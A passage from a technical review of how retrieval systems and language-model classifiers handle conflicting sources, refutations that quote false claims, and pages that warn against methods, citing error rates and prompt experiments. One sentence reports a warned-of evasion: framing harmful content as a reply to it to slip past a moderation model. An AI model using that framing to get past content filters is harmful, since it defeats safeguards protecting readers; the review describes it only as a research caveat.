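*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) addresses sources that disagree for different reasons. If someone asks when Michael Jordan was born, two pages may correctly give different years, 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for a professor. A page that gives 1998 is wrong, and the answer should leave that year out.

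MADAM-RAG assigns each document to a separate copy of a language model, which answers from that document alone. Another copy summarizes the answers, and the first copies can then revise their answers over several rounds. Giving every document its own copy keeps the method from ignoring an answer just because fewer documents support it. With five documents and three rounds, it takes up to 18 model calls instead of one.

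MADAM-RAG beat earlier methods by up to 15.8 percentage points on a test of resistance to misinformation. On a harder test that combined ambiguous questions with false and irrelevant documents, the best ordinary method gave a fully correct answer only 32.6% of the time. MADAM-RAG did better but still struggled when one answer had many more supporting documents than another.

The method doesn't check whether a document endorses the answer it contains. The documents in the harder test were excerpts of at most 100 words, so one could include the recipe Scocca quoted but omit his verdict on it. The copy of the model assigned to that excerpt would then defend "five minutes" as the answer, with no sign that Scocca had rejected it.

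Medical sources often conflict because the evidence has changed. Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, had five models answer questions about medicines using research abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. Contradictions between very similar abstracts made the answers less accurate. The researchers found contradictions by pairing similar sentences from different abstracts and having an entailment model estimate whether they conflicted. Because the entailment model saw each sentence without the surrounding text, this method could mistake a description of an old belief for the source paper's own view.

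A system can also leave a conflict unresolved. *EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) converts each chunk into a measure of support for the possible answers. When chunks disagree, it reports more uncertainty instead of averaging out the disagreement. That could lead a chatbot to show both views or decline to choose between them.

### Refutations mistaken for the claims they quote

A filter that removes pages containing false or harmful claims may also remove refutations, since they contain the same claims. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) measured this in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, using pairs of texts. One text in each pair made a hateful or false statement, and the other answered it, often repeating some of its words.

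When asked whether a reply used problematic language or only mentioned it, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. The rate of the opposite mistake was about 4% for each.

When asked simply to detect misinformation, as a moderation system would, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.2% of the replies that corrected false claims. Across both hate speech and misinformation, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies where it had confused mention with use, compared with 4.5% of the others.

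GPT-4 made more errors on corrections that contained quotation marks, even though the marks should signal that the words belong to someone else. It wrongly flagged 25% of these corrections, compared with 9.8% of those without quotation marks. The 25% figure appears to rest on only about 20 texts, and Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people use direct quotation for more severe language, so the marks may not have caused the extra errors.

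GPT-4 did better when the prompt defined use and mention, stated that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful, gave examples, and asked the model to reason step by step.

| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that teaches the distinction |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections wrongly flagged as misinformation | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Misinformation correctly flagged | 92.0% | 89.6% |
| Replies to hate speech wrongly flagged as hateful | 8.9% | 1.6% |
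| Hate speech correctly flagged | 80.0% | 77.6% |

The prompt therefore kept many refutations from being wrongly flagged, but it also let through slightly more harmful text. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people could exploit this by presenting harmful content as a reply to such content. They tested older models on short texts, so the error rates may not apply to current chatbots or to long articles.

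A search engine would do better to keep the refutation and use its label. A page that rejects a claim is often the best source for a question about that claim. Deleting it could leave only pages that endorse the claim, the situation in which GPT-5 did so badly.

### Pages that recommend one thing and warn against another

Each TREC question is about whether one treatment works, so a page's stance on that treatment is well defined. The question "How do I clean a cast-iron pan?" doesn't name a method for a page to endorse or reject. The invented page about cast iron recommends hot water and a soft brush but warns against the dishwasher, so a single label for the whole page would be wrong about either the recommended method or the dishwasher.

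A system can get around this by treating each step of its proposed answer as a separate target. Before showing the five-item list, it would check whether the page recommends the dishwasher, whether it recommends soaking the pan overnight, and so on. The extra checks can be fast. Yang and colleagues' classifier labeled 20 documents in about 1.5% of the time a model took to write an answer, or 16% without a graphics processor.

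The accuracy of the labels is less certain. Yang and colleagues' classifier scored 0.97 out of 1 for recognizing neutral documents, but only about 0.85 for supporting and opposing ones. Most of its errors came from confusing support with opposition, the mistake that turns a warning into advice. The classifier started out as an entailment model, and such models can overlook a negation when two texts share most of their words. Vera uses the same family of language model as MonoT5, whose largest version ranked only about half of the negation pairs in NevIR correctly. Further training on stance examples should help, but neither study reports a separate test on negated text.

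The classifier also has to receive the words that determine the stance. Vera gets an excerpt chosen for its relevance, and the classifier of Yang and colleagues processes at most 256 tokens at a time, so either could receive a list without its heading. The TREC organizers faced a similar problem when choosing a collection of web pages. Clarke and colleagues found many cases where the cleaned version, intended for training language models, had lost section headings and other important material, so they used the uncleaned version. With the cleaned text, a classifier might have labeled a list of things to avoid as a list of recommendations, the same error it was supposed to catch in the extractor's output.
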